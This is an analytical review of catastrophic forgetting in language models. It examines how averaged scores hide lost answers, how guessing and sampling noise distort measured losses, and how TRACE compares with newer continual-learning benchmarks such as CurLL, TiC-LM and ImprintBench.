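A council clerk who asks for a summary and gets five words is worse off, even if the model's weights still hold the knowledge needed to write it. The clerk can't train a probe or remove a direction from a weight update, and would need to know the answer already to search for a suffix. A score from ordinary prompts is therefore a reasonable measure of what users get. *CapTrack* similarly treats forgetting as a loss of capabilities, not only of stored knowledge.

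But this argument does not justify every low score. A model that answers "hawkish" instead of the letter B on FOMC scores zero, even though a person would find the answer almost as useful. The same answer is useless to a program that accepts only a single letter. A benchmark's scoring should therefore reflect how people will use the output. A loss that the user can fix by rewording the request is also less serious than one that requires retraining.

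How developers repair a model depends on whether it has lost knowledge or only access to it. A few examples or a small amount of replay may restore access, but the model needs the original material again if the knowledge is gone. Lost access can still do serious damage before it is repaired. The chat model that stopped refusing harmful requests needed only ten examples to recover, but it would have helped anyone with such requests until it received them.

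## Can average scores hide what a model forgets?

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 test questions correctly before some further training, and 600 afterwards. Its average score shows no forgetting, but the individual answers may have changed a lot:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong before | 100 | 300 |

The model lost 100 right answers, which is 10% of all the questions and a sixth of those it used to get right. It also gained 100 right answers on other questions, so its average score stayed the same.

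Backward transfer (BWT) and the general ability delta both average over questions and then over tests, so gains can cancel losses at either step. After TRACE training, a general ability delta of −2.58 hid the collapse on GSM8K because gains on other tests partly offset it. *InstructReplay* (2026) prevents cancelling between tests by counting a rise on any of its five benchmarks as zero when it averages the falls. It also reports the largest single fall. Gains and losses on questions within each benchmark can still cancel.

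### Counting lost and gained answers

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object to averages because pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable. Knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare a model's answers to the same questions before and after training, and count the changes in each direction:

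Lost share = questions right before and wrong after / all questions

Gained share = questions wrong before and right after / all questions

They call the gained share "backward transfer", but it differs from BWT as defined earlier and can never be negative. The gained share minus the lost share is the ordinary change in accuracy.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the k options. With four options, a guessing model gets one question right for every three it gets wrong, so the wrong answers give an estimate of the lucky ones:

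Lucky share = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1)

They then estimate how many lucky answers turn wrong after training, and subtract these from the lost share:

Loss from guessing = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Corrected loss = lost share − loss from guessing, or 0 if this is negative

If the 1,000 questions above have four options each, the lucky share before training is 0.4 / 3, or 13.3%. Multiplying by 0.4 gives a loss from guessing of 5.3%, so the corrected loss is 4.7% instead of 10%. The gained share shrinks by the same amount. (The paper's own example is a fall from 80% to 70% with a raw loss of 10%. It gives a corrected loss of about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

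This correction can be too small. It assumes that a lucky answer is no more likely to be wrong after training than any other answer. But a model that guessed on a question before training will often guess on it again, and with four options it will then be wrong 75% of the time. Suppose the model answers 467 questions from knowledge and guesses on the other 533, both before and after training. It gets 133 of its guesses right the first time, for a total of 600 correct answers. On the second attempt, 100 of those 133 turn wrong and 100 other guesses turn right. The opening example could therefore be entirely luck, with no change in knowledge, and the formula would still give a loss of 4.7%.

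The correction can also be too large because it assumes random guessing. A model that consistently picks the same wrong option will change its answers less often than the formula predicts.

### What released models lost

Harmon and colleagues compared public models before and after a stage of training, rather than training models themselves. They compared nearly 30 pairs on 12 benchmarks, which divide into about 100 smaller tests. The 2026 version of the paper adds six sets of maths problems without answer options. These are some of the overall results, as percentages of questions after the correction for guessing. A base model has been through pretraining but not instruction tuning.

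| Training | Resulting model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Continued pretraining on maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
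| Reasoning, from a chat model, little data | s1.1-7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, much data | OpenThinker3-7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning about code, from a chat model | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

The problem in the opening example occurred in practice with Llama 3.1. Instruction tuning raised its average score by only about 0.6 points, yet by this measure the model lost more than a tenth of the answers.

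Continued pretraining brought few gains outside the new domain, while reasoning training from a base model brought large gains, especially in maths. There, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained 35.0% of the multiple-choice questions and lost 3.3%. Larger models usually lost less. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the share of questions lost fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. But on TRACE, the larger models lost more on the general tests.

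Models trained on narrow data had larger score losses, but part of the loss came from a change in answer format. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a Python program, or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. As a check, Harmon and colleagues used another language model to extract the answers, which reduced the most extreme losses but left the overall pattern the same.

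A comparison of released models found no consistent difference in forgetting between supervised and reinforcement training. This is weak evidence against the controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, because the released models also differ in size, data and starting point.

Harmon and colleagues conclude that common training methods cause much less forgetting than the continual-learning literature suggests, and they cite a study of fine-tuning on TRACE as one example of severe forgetting. Both findings can be true because developers often train on broad mixtures of data and can discard a model that turns out badly, whereas a TRACE experiment deliberately trains on one narrow task after another.

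### Which areas of knowledge lost most?

Harmon and colleagues found the largest losses after instruction tuning in Culture and Knowledge. Llama 3.1 lost 25.3% of Culture questions and 20.6% of Knowledge questions, but only 5.9% in science and technology.

The tests cover less than the names of these areas suggest. Culture consists of two BBH tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. Knowledge includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. History, geography and world religions come under liberal arts, where Llama 3.1 lost only 7.6%.

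The prompts also differed. Those for base models included worked examples, because base models often give unusable answers without them, while those for instruction-tuned models had none. Besides showing the format, the examples may have helped the base models with an unusual task such as recommending films.

Pairs in which both models were instruction-tuned avoid this problem. In most of them, the model lost less in Knowledge than it did overall, but still lost more in Culture. For example, s1.1-7B lost 5.7% in Knowledge and 12.1% in Culture, compared with 7.7% overall. The prompts may therefore explain much of the apparent loss in Knowledge, but probably not all of the loss in Culture.

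### How many answers change without any training?

A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. Harmon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, so a model could answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next without any training in between.

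They ran each data set at least three times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the losses. This shows that the totals are stable, but every comparison between two runs still contains some random changes, and the correction for guessing removes only part of them.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) show that a model's average score can stay almost the same while many of its answers change. They gave unchanged models the same four-option questions ten times. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 63.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points between runs. Yet it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 62% of the questions. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did so on 91%.

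These figures give a rough estimate of the false losses. Llama was consistently right on 49% of the questions, so it must have been right on a little over a third of its attempts at the questions it answered inconsistently. If it was equally likely to get each of those questions right, about 9% of all questions would go from right to wrong between two runs of the same model. The correction for guessing would remove about half of that, leaving an apparent loss of 4 to 5%. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives about 1%.

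The estimate is probably somewhat high, since the models will have answered some of the inconsistent questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They also had to name a letter immediately, whereas the models in the study by Harmon and colleagues could usually reason first. Still, random changes could account for a good part of the 7 to 9% losses in the smaller models. They could also explain some of the apparent advantage of larger models, which answer more consistently.

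Harmon and colleagues do not report a repeat run of an unchanged model. The closest comparison is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They suspect that reinforcement training barely changed it. It lost 1.3% of the answers and gained 1.4%, so random changes probably explain little of QwQ-32B's 5.4% loss. There is no similar comparison for the 7-billion-parameter models.

The 2026 version includes a stricter check, which counts a question only if two runs before training agree with each other and two runs after training do too. If a model gets a question right half the time both before and after training, the chance of a false loss is 1 in 4 with single runs and 1 in 16 with this rule. The results correlated closely with the corrected losses across the smaller tests, which supports the comparisons between areas and models. However, the correlation could be close even if all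 the losses were too high.

The simplest remedy is to test the original model twice and count the "losses" between the two runs. Only losses above that number are evidence of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues have published the models' answers to each question, so other researchers could do this without running the models again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also favours comparing models on the same questions, because this can reveal differences several times smaller than comparing averages can.

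### Losses without random sampling

Another remedy is to avoid sampling. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) scored multiple-choice questions by the probabilities the model gave to the options. They trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four other tasks, three of them multiple-choice. After training, 3.56% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, a net gain of only 0.05 points.

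They also trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on C-STANCE, the first task in TRACE, at several learning rates. The last column below shows the share of originally right answers that were still right after training, averaged over the same four tasks:

| Learning rate | Gain on C-STANCE | Average change on other tasks | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 | −0.1 | 97.0% |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | −2.0 | 89.6% |
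| 0.000003 | +9.7 | −3.0 | 82.2% |

At the highest of these rates, the average score fell by 3 points, but the model lost nearly 18% of its right answers, and its score on the worst of the four tasks fell by almost 20 points. At the lowest rate, the model learned slightly more about C-STANCE with far less damage.

A model can start getting a question wrong without having lost knowledge. If it gives two options almost equal probabilities, a tiny change in its weights can reverse their order. Recording how far the probability of the right answer fell would distinguish these near-ties from answers the model used to know well.

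### What averages on TRACE and conventional suites leave open

A model's average scores before and after further training limit how many correct answers it can have lost, but sometimes only loosely. The share of questions it used to get right and now gets wrong is at least the fall in its score. That share is at most the share it got right before or the share it gets wrong afterwards, whichever is smaller.

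After full fine-tuning on TRACE, the smaller LLaMA-2 got so few GSM8K questions right that tracking individual answers would add little. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 46.56 to 46.43, but the model could have gone from right to wrong on anywhere from 0.1% to 46.6% of the questions, because newly correct answers could offset the losses. It is therefore much less certain that its knowledge held steady than that its maths scores collapsed. Similarly, the positive backward transfer (BWT) with replay shows that gains on the earlier tasks outweighed losses, but the model may still have got many questions wrong that it previously got right.

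Average scores can hide more forgetting on hard tests than on easy ones. A model that scores 92% on AG News both before and after later training can have gone from right to wrong on at most 8% of the questions. On a TRACE task where it scores 50% both times, it could have done so on up to 50%. Researchers who switch to harder suites therefore have more reason to check how individual answers changed.

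Counting losses separately from gains is straightforward on the conventional suites because every answer is right or wrong, although many tasks have only two options and need a large correction for guessing. For the TRACE tasks that give partial credit, an experimenter could add up the drops in score on individual items separately from the rises. The experimenter would also need to run the same model again, because a summary's score changes whenever its wording does.

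Researchers already test models on the earlier tasks after each stage of training, so they would only need to save the individual answers. Without those answers, we can't tell from the published averages whether models forget more of what they knew on TRACE or on the conventional suites.

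## Is TRACE still demanding enough, and what do newer benchmarks add?

Wang and colleagues chose TRACE's data sets in 2023 because they were new, difficult and varied. The data is no longer new, but the tasks are still hard enough that current small models improve a lot with training and then lose some of that gain. TRACE's scoring and its short, fixed sequence of tasks are now bigger problems than its age. Newer benchmarks fix several of these weaknesses, but they usually lack something that TRACE has.

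### Newer models still forget on TRACE

Only three of TRACE's eight tasks (C-STANCE, FOMC and MeetingBank) use data sets from 2023. ScienceQA and NumGLUE date from 2022, 20Minuten from 2021 and Py150 from 2016. Some of the data was therefore old when TRACE came out, and the developers of any later model could have collected all of it. MRCL is much stricter, because its tasks came out in the same year as the model it tested.

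The table compares three chat models after full sequential fine-tuning in the main task order. The LLaMA-2 figures come from Wang and colleagues, the Llama 3.1 figures from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, and the Qwen3 figures from *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation*. The first column of scores can be calculated from the other two.

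| Model | Average just after learning | Average at the end | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 56.0 | 48.7 | −8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.7 | 50.8 | −17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 66.0 | 59.7 | −7.2 |

The newer models learn the tasks about 10 points better than LLaMA-2 did, but Llama 3.1 then forgets twice as much. The newer models also still have a lot to gain from training. In tests by Siddika and colleagues, Qwen3-4B averaged 46.6 without training on the tasks but with worked examples in the prompt, about 19 points below the 66.0 in the table. LLaMA-2's gain, measured in a similar way, was 17 points. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) describes TRACE as leaving models substantial room to adapt. The Qwen3 comparison supports that description, though it is rough because it combines two teams' experiments.

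Chen, Zhu and colleagues also report heavy forgetting for Qwen2.5-7B (−13.9) and Qwen3-8B (−10.9), but one of the two sets of scores probably contains an error. With replay, Qwen3-8B's final score is exactly 0.40 points above Qwen2.5-7B's on six of the eight tasks, and without replay the gap is 0.39 or 0.40 on six tasks. Two separately trained models would not differ by nearly the same amount on tasks as different as Python, arithmetic and meeting summaries.

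Part of Llama 3.1's large loss may come from heavier training, since its schedule had 40 passes through the data sets, compared with 28 for LLaMA-2. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained two copies of a tiny model, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a penalty for forgetting. The first copy improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had little capacity left, so it could learn more Spanish only by losing some English. Developers now often train small models for very long periods, which may make these models more prone to forgetting than LLaMA-2. But the experiment used models with only 6 million parameters, and replay mattered more than model size.

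Results on LLaMA-2 may therefore be a poor guide to newer models, yet several papers from 2026 still rely on it, including Zhang and colleagues' paper on SAE-FD. Using the older model lets researchers compare their results with earlier papers, but published baselines for it vary so much that the comparison is often of little use.

A small amount of replay prevents much of the forgetting. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues mixed 1% of each earlier task's data (about 50 examples per task) into Llama 3.1's training, BWT improved from −17.1 to −5.4. Without replay, the model's final C-STANCE score was 23.3, well below chance, so it had probably stopped giving answers in the right form. TRACE can still reveal forgetting in newer models, but it is a weak test of methods that are allowed to keep even a few old examples.

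### What the German and meeting scores measure

The score on 20Minuten, the German simplification task, has hardly changed in three years. It was 40.8 for LLaMA-2, 41.3 for Llama 3.1 and 40.9 for Qwen3-4B after sequential fine-tuning. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the final scores for five training methods all fell between 40.8 and 41.0. The SARI metric probably fails to measure real differences in how well these models simplify German. Because 20Minuten is one of the eight tasks in TRACE's average score, it adds almost the same amount to every model's average.

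MeetingBank has a different problem, as an example in the paper by Chen, Zhu and colleagues shows. Denver's city council is discussing a $1 million incentive to keep Pepsi in the city. One member objects, another says the plan will bring nearly 500 jobs, and the council approves it by 11 votes to 1. The reference summary leaves out the objection, the number of jobs and the vote. It gives the company's legal name, the length of the contract, a file number and the dates of two other meetings, none of which are in the transcript. It also describes the contract twice in almost the same words.

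No model could work out those details from the transcript. But a model could learn the standard wording of council notices from thousands of such pairs, which would raise its ROUGE-L score. A later fall in the score might then mean that the model had stopped using that wording, not that it had become worse at summarising. One example can't show how common such references are. But if many are like this, it would help explain why MeetingBank scores fall so far in some experiments and recover with a little replay.

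Long transcripts add to the difficulty. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report an average length of 3,550 tokens but limit training sequences to 2,048, so an average meeting transcript does not fit in full.

### A short sequence, usually in one order

Most TRACE papers test only the main task order, although LLaMA-2's final average fell by 16 points when Wang and colleagues changed it. Results in *Beyond Static Models*, the survey by Chen and colleagues, suggest that order can matter more when tasks are varied. The table shows the difference in average accuracy between two task orders for three methods that protect against forgetting, all tested on T5-Large:

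| Method | Long suite of classification tasks | Mixed tasks from SuperNI |
|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| C-LoRA | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| LFPT5 | 0.8 | 9.3 |

The pattern does not hold for every method. TaSL changed little on either suite, and SeqLoRA scored only about 7 on the mixed tasks in both orders, so its score had little room to fall. The forgetting rates for the mixed tasks average to the same figures Liang and Li report, so they are probably not independent confirmation. Still, a method that looks stable on classification tasks may depend heavily on task order when the tasks are more varied, and a single TRACE run can't show this.

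TRACE also involves little training by current standards. Its training items total about 28 million tokens, nearly two-thirds of them in MeetingBank, based on the average lengths in the paper by Chen, Zhu and colleagues. A developer who updates a model every month for years would use far more text.

Some researchers have changed TRACE's length. *CRAFT* (2026) extends it to 15 tasks by adding seven conventional ones, including AG News, Yelp and BoolQ. These additions bring back the kind of data TRACE was meant to replace. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) keeps only FOMC, ScienceQA and NumGLUE-cm, with 500 training examples each. This version has no summarisation, code or languages other than English, so its results are weak evidence about the full suite.

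In their survey, Chen and colleagues criticise the field's benchmarks more generally. Most have only 5 to 15 tasks, which makes it hard to study long-term forgetting, so they call for sequences of more than 50 tasks that cover several stages of training. They also found no benchmark dedicated to conflicts between old and new values. If a developer taught a model a new safety rule that contradicted an earlier one, for example, BWT would count the intended change in behaviour as forgetting.

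### Starting from a model that has seen nothing

CurLL, a benchmark by Kalyan and colleagues, trains a model from scratch, which removes the uncertainty about what the model has already seen. It follows school curricula for children up to about age 10, divided into five stages with more than 1,300 specific skills. A language model wrote 23.4 billion tokens of stories, questions and instructions to teach these skills. One story, about a young bear walking through a forest with his mother, is followed by questions about who went and what the forest smelled like.

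Kalyan and colleagues trained one 135-million-parameter model on the stages in order and another on the same data mixed together. They measure forgetting as the gap between the two models on earlier stages. This is a useful control because only the order of the data differs. The model trained in order did better on the latest stage but worse on earlier ones.

CurLL also maps which skills depend on which others. The largest gaps were in physical development at the first stage and digital literacy at the second, and few later skills depend on either. A likely explanation is that later lessons give the model practice in the skills they build on, much as replay would. However, this evidence comes from only two skills, and physical development belongs to a separate curriculum for younger children, so later stages may hardly mention it.

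Unlike CurLL, TRACE does not show which skills support one another. But CurLL's material is simple, and a single language model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the data, mapped the skills, selected the test questions and graded the answers. That model's mistakes or biases could affect all four. CurLL can show that forgetting occurs on easy, unfamiliar material, but not how a large chat model forgets difficult tasks.

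### Eleven years of web pages

Existing sequences are short, so Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built a longer one in *TiC-LM* from 114 monthly collections of web pages, spanning May 2013 to July 2024. They pretrained a model on the first month, then updated it on each later month in turn. In the longest runs, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens, roughly 100 times as many as all of TRACE contains.

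Their main measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For each month, they compare the logarithm of the model's perplexity with that of a reference model trained on all the months together. What they call backward transfer is the average of this gap over earlier months. Unlike BWT, it is worse when it is higher, and it includes material the model never learned well in the first place. These are some results for models with 3 billion parameters:

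| Training | Gap on earlier months | Gap on current month | Average on 22 general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates, no protection | 0.082 | −0.011 | 49.6 |
| Half of each update is replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 50.1 |
| Half replay, learning rate also falls over the years | −0.002 | 0.016 | 49.3 |
| New model from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 50.6 |

Without protection against forgetting, perplexity on earlier months was about 8.5% higher than the reference model's. Replay with a falling learning rate removed the gap and used 62% less computation than repeatedly retraining from scratch.

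The general tests hardly distinguish the continual methods in this comparison, which all averaged between 48.8 and 50.1. A measure like TRACE's general ability delta would therefore not have shown most of the difference in how well the models predict old web pages. The models could also get worse at predicting those pages without losing much general ability. Li and colleagues tried tests based on right and wrong answers but found the results too noisy, so the benchmark shows little about what a user would lose.

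The TiC-LM models with 1 billion parameters had slightly larger gaps on earlier months than those with 3 billion. Yıldız and colleagues, in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, also found that smaller models learned and forgot the most when pretraining moved from one domain to another. But on TRACE, the larger LLaMA-2 model lost more on the general tests. Smaller models may lose more of their ability to predict old text, while larger ones have more of the tested skills to lose when they train on narrow tasks.

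Yıldız and colleagues' benchmark also tests different domain orders, which few TRACE experiments do. Models specialised better when similar domains followed one another, while a random order led to better transfer and final performance. The best order may therefore depend on whether the developer wants a specialist or a generalist.

### When the old answer is out of date

Every answer in TRACE stays correct throughout the sequence, so remembering is always good, but it isn't always good for a model that has to keep up with a changing world. In TiC-LM, replaying older data improved predictions of documentation for NumPy, a programming library that dates from 1995, but worsened them for PyTorch, which was released in 2016. The model could learn nothing about PyTorch from pages written before its release, and those pages took up training time.

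*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) directly tests whether a model can replace old facts and keep the rest. It uses four snapshots of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, all taken after Qwen3-8B's training data ends. At each of three stages, the model learns 500 changed facts and is then tested on those and on others that stayed the same. The score, F1, measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

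With self-distillation, which trains a model while keeping it close to its own earlier outputs, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 after the first stage to 0.15 after the third. Yet in another part of the same study, where the model learned tool use, finance and then biology, self-distillation was the only method to finish all three tasks at or above its starting scores. A ranking based only on TRACE-style tasks could therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong method for updating facts.

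GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, handled changing facts better, learning some new ones without a matching loss on the old ones. But its accuracy dropped when the researchers used it to train the model to predict from company reports whether a share price would rise, because the feedback was noisy. The researchers tested only one model, with its reasoning mode switched off, and the best score on changed facts was only 0.24. The results support testing fact updates separately, but they are too limited to rank the methods reliably.

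The study also found forgetting in a method that never changes the model's weights. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the instructions in the prompt, improved performance on financial questions by almost 40%. After GEPA rewrote the prompt for biology, nearly all of that gain was gone. Developers who keep a model's weights fixed can still lose what it has learned if they store that learning in a prompt and later edit the prompt.

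### Using new information without being asked for it

A model can repeat a new fact without being able to use it. Suppose a software library renames a function. After training on the announcement, a model might state the new name but still write programs with the old one.

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, introduces ImprintBench to test for this. It covers news, changes to open-source software and the changing histories of individual users. Some questions ask for a new fact directly, while others require the model to:

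- replace an outdated belief
- recognise an indirect reference
- combine new facts with older knowledge
- use a fact that is relevant but not mentioned
- admit that it doesn't know something

Both retrieval systems, which look information up, and methods that train the model failed systematically. Such failures can be large. In *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (Li, 2025), the best models that had continued pretraining on updated facts scored below 2% on questions that required reasoning with those facts.

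ImprintBench can generate new questions automatically from recent material, so it deals with ageing better than any fixed data set. But it mainly tests whether a model has absorbed new information, not whether it has kept its older skills, so a model could do well on it and still lose the ability to solve maths problems.

*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) differs more from TRACE. It tests whether AI systems improve with experience in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. Its first experiments use only notes, retrieval and the text in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, so they cannot show whether training causes forgetting.

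### How the benchmarks compare

| Benchmark | Content | Length | Freshness | What counts as forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Classification, summaries, code, arithmetic and German | 8 tasks, about 28 million tokens | Data from 2016 to 2023 | Lower scores on earlier tasks, or on general tests |
| CurLL | Children's stories, questions and instructions | 5 stages, 23.4 billion tokens | Model starts from scratch | Lower scores than a model trained on the same data mixed together |
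| TiC-LM | Web pages | 114 months, up to 440 billion tokens in the main runs | Model starts from scratch | Worse prediction of earlier months than a model trained on all of them |
| Yıldız and colleagues | Text from different domains | One stage per domain | – | Loss of what the model learned about earlier domains |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | Separate skills, changing facts, company reports and web tasks | 3 to 6 training stages, or up to 10 linked web tasks | Facts up to February 2026, with some older data | Lower scores on earlier tasks or unchanged facts |
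| ImprintBench | News, software changes and user histories | 3 domains, 6 kinds of question | New questions generated automatically | Not its main subject; it tests use of new information |

None of the newer benchmarks fully replaces TRACE. CurLL and TiC-LM control the model's training data, but they require training from scratch, so they can't measure what an existing chat model would lose. ImprintBench and the Wikipedia stream use fresh facts, but they don't test how learning to write code or summarise meetings affects other skills.

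Researchers could also update TRACE itself. City councils keep publishing summaries of their meetings, and programmers keep writing Python, so new versions of MeetingBank and Py150 would need little extra annotation. Updating FOMC and C-STANCE would require people to label new statements and posts. Using only material written after a model's release would solve the problem of age, but the new MeetingBank would still need reference summaries that contain only information from the transcript.
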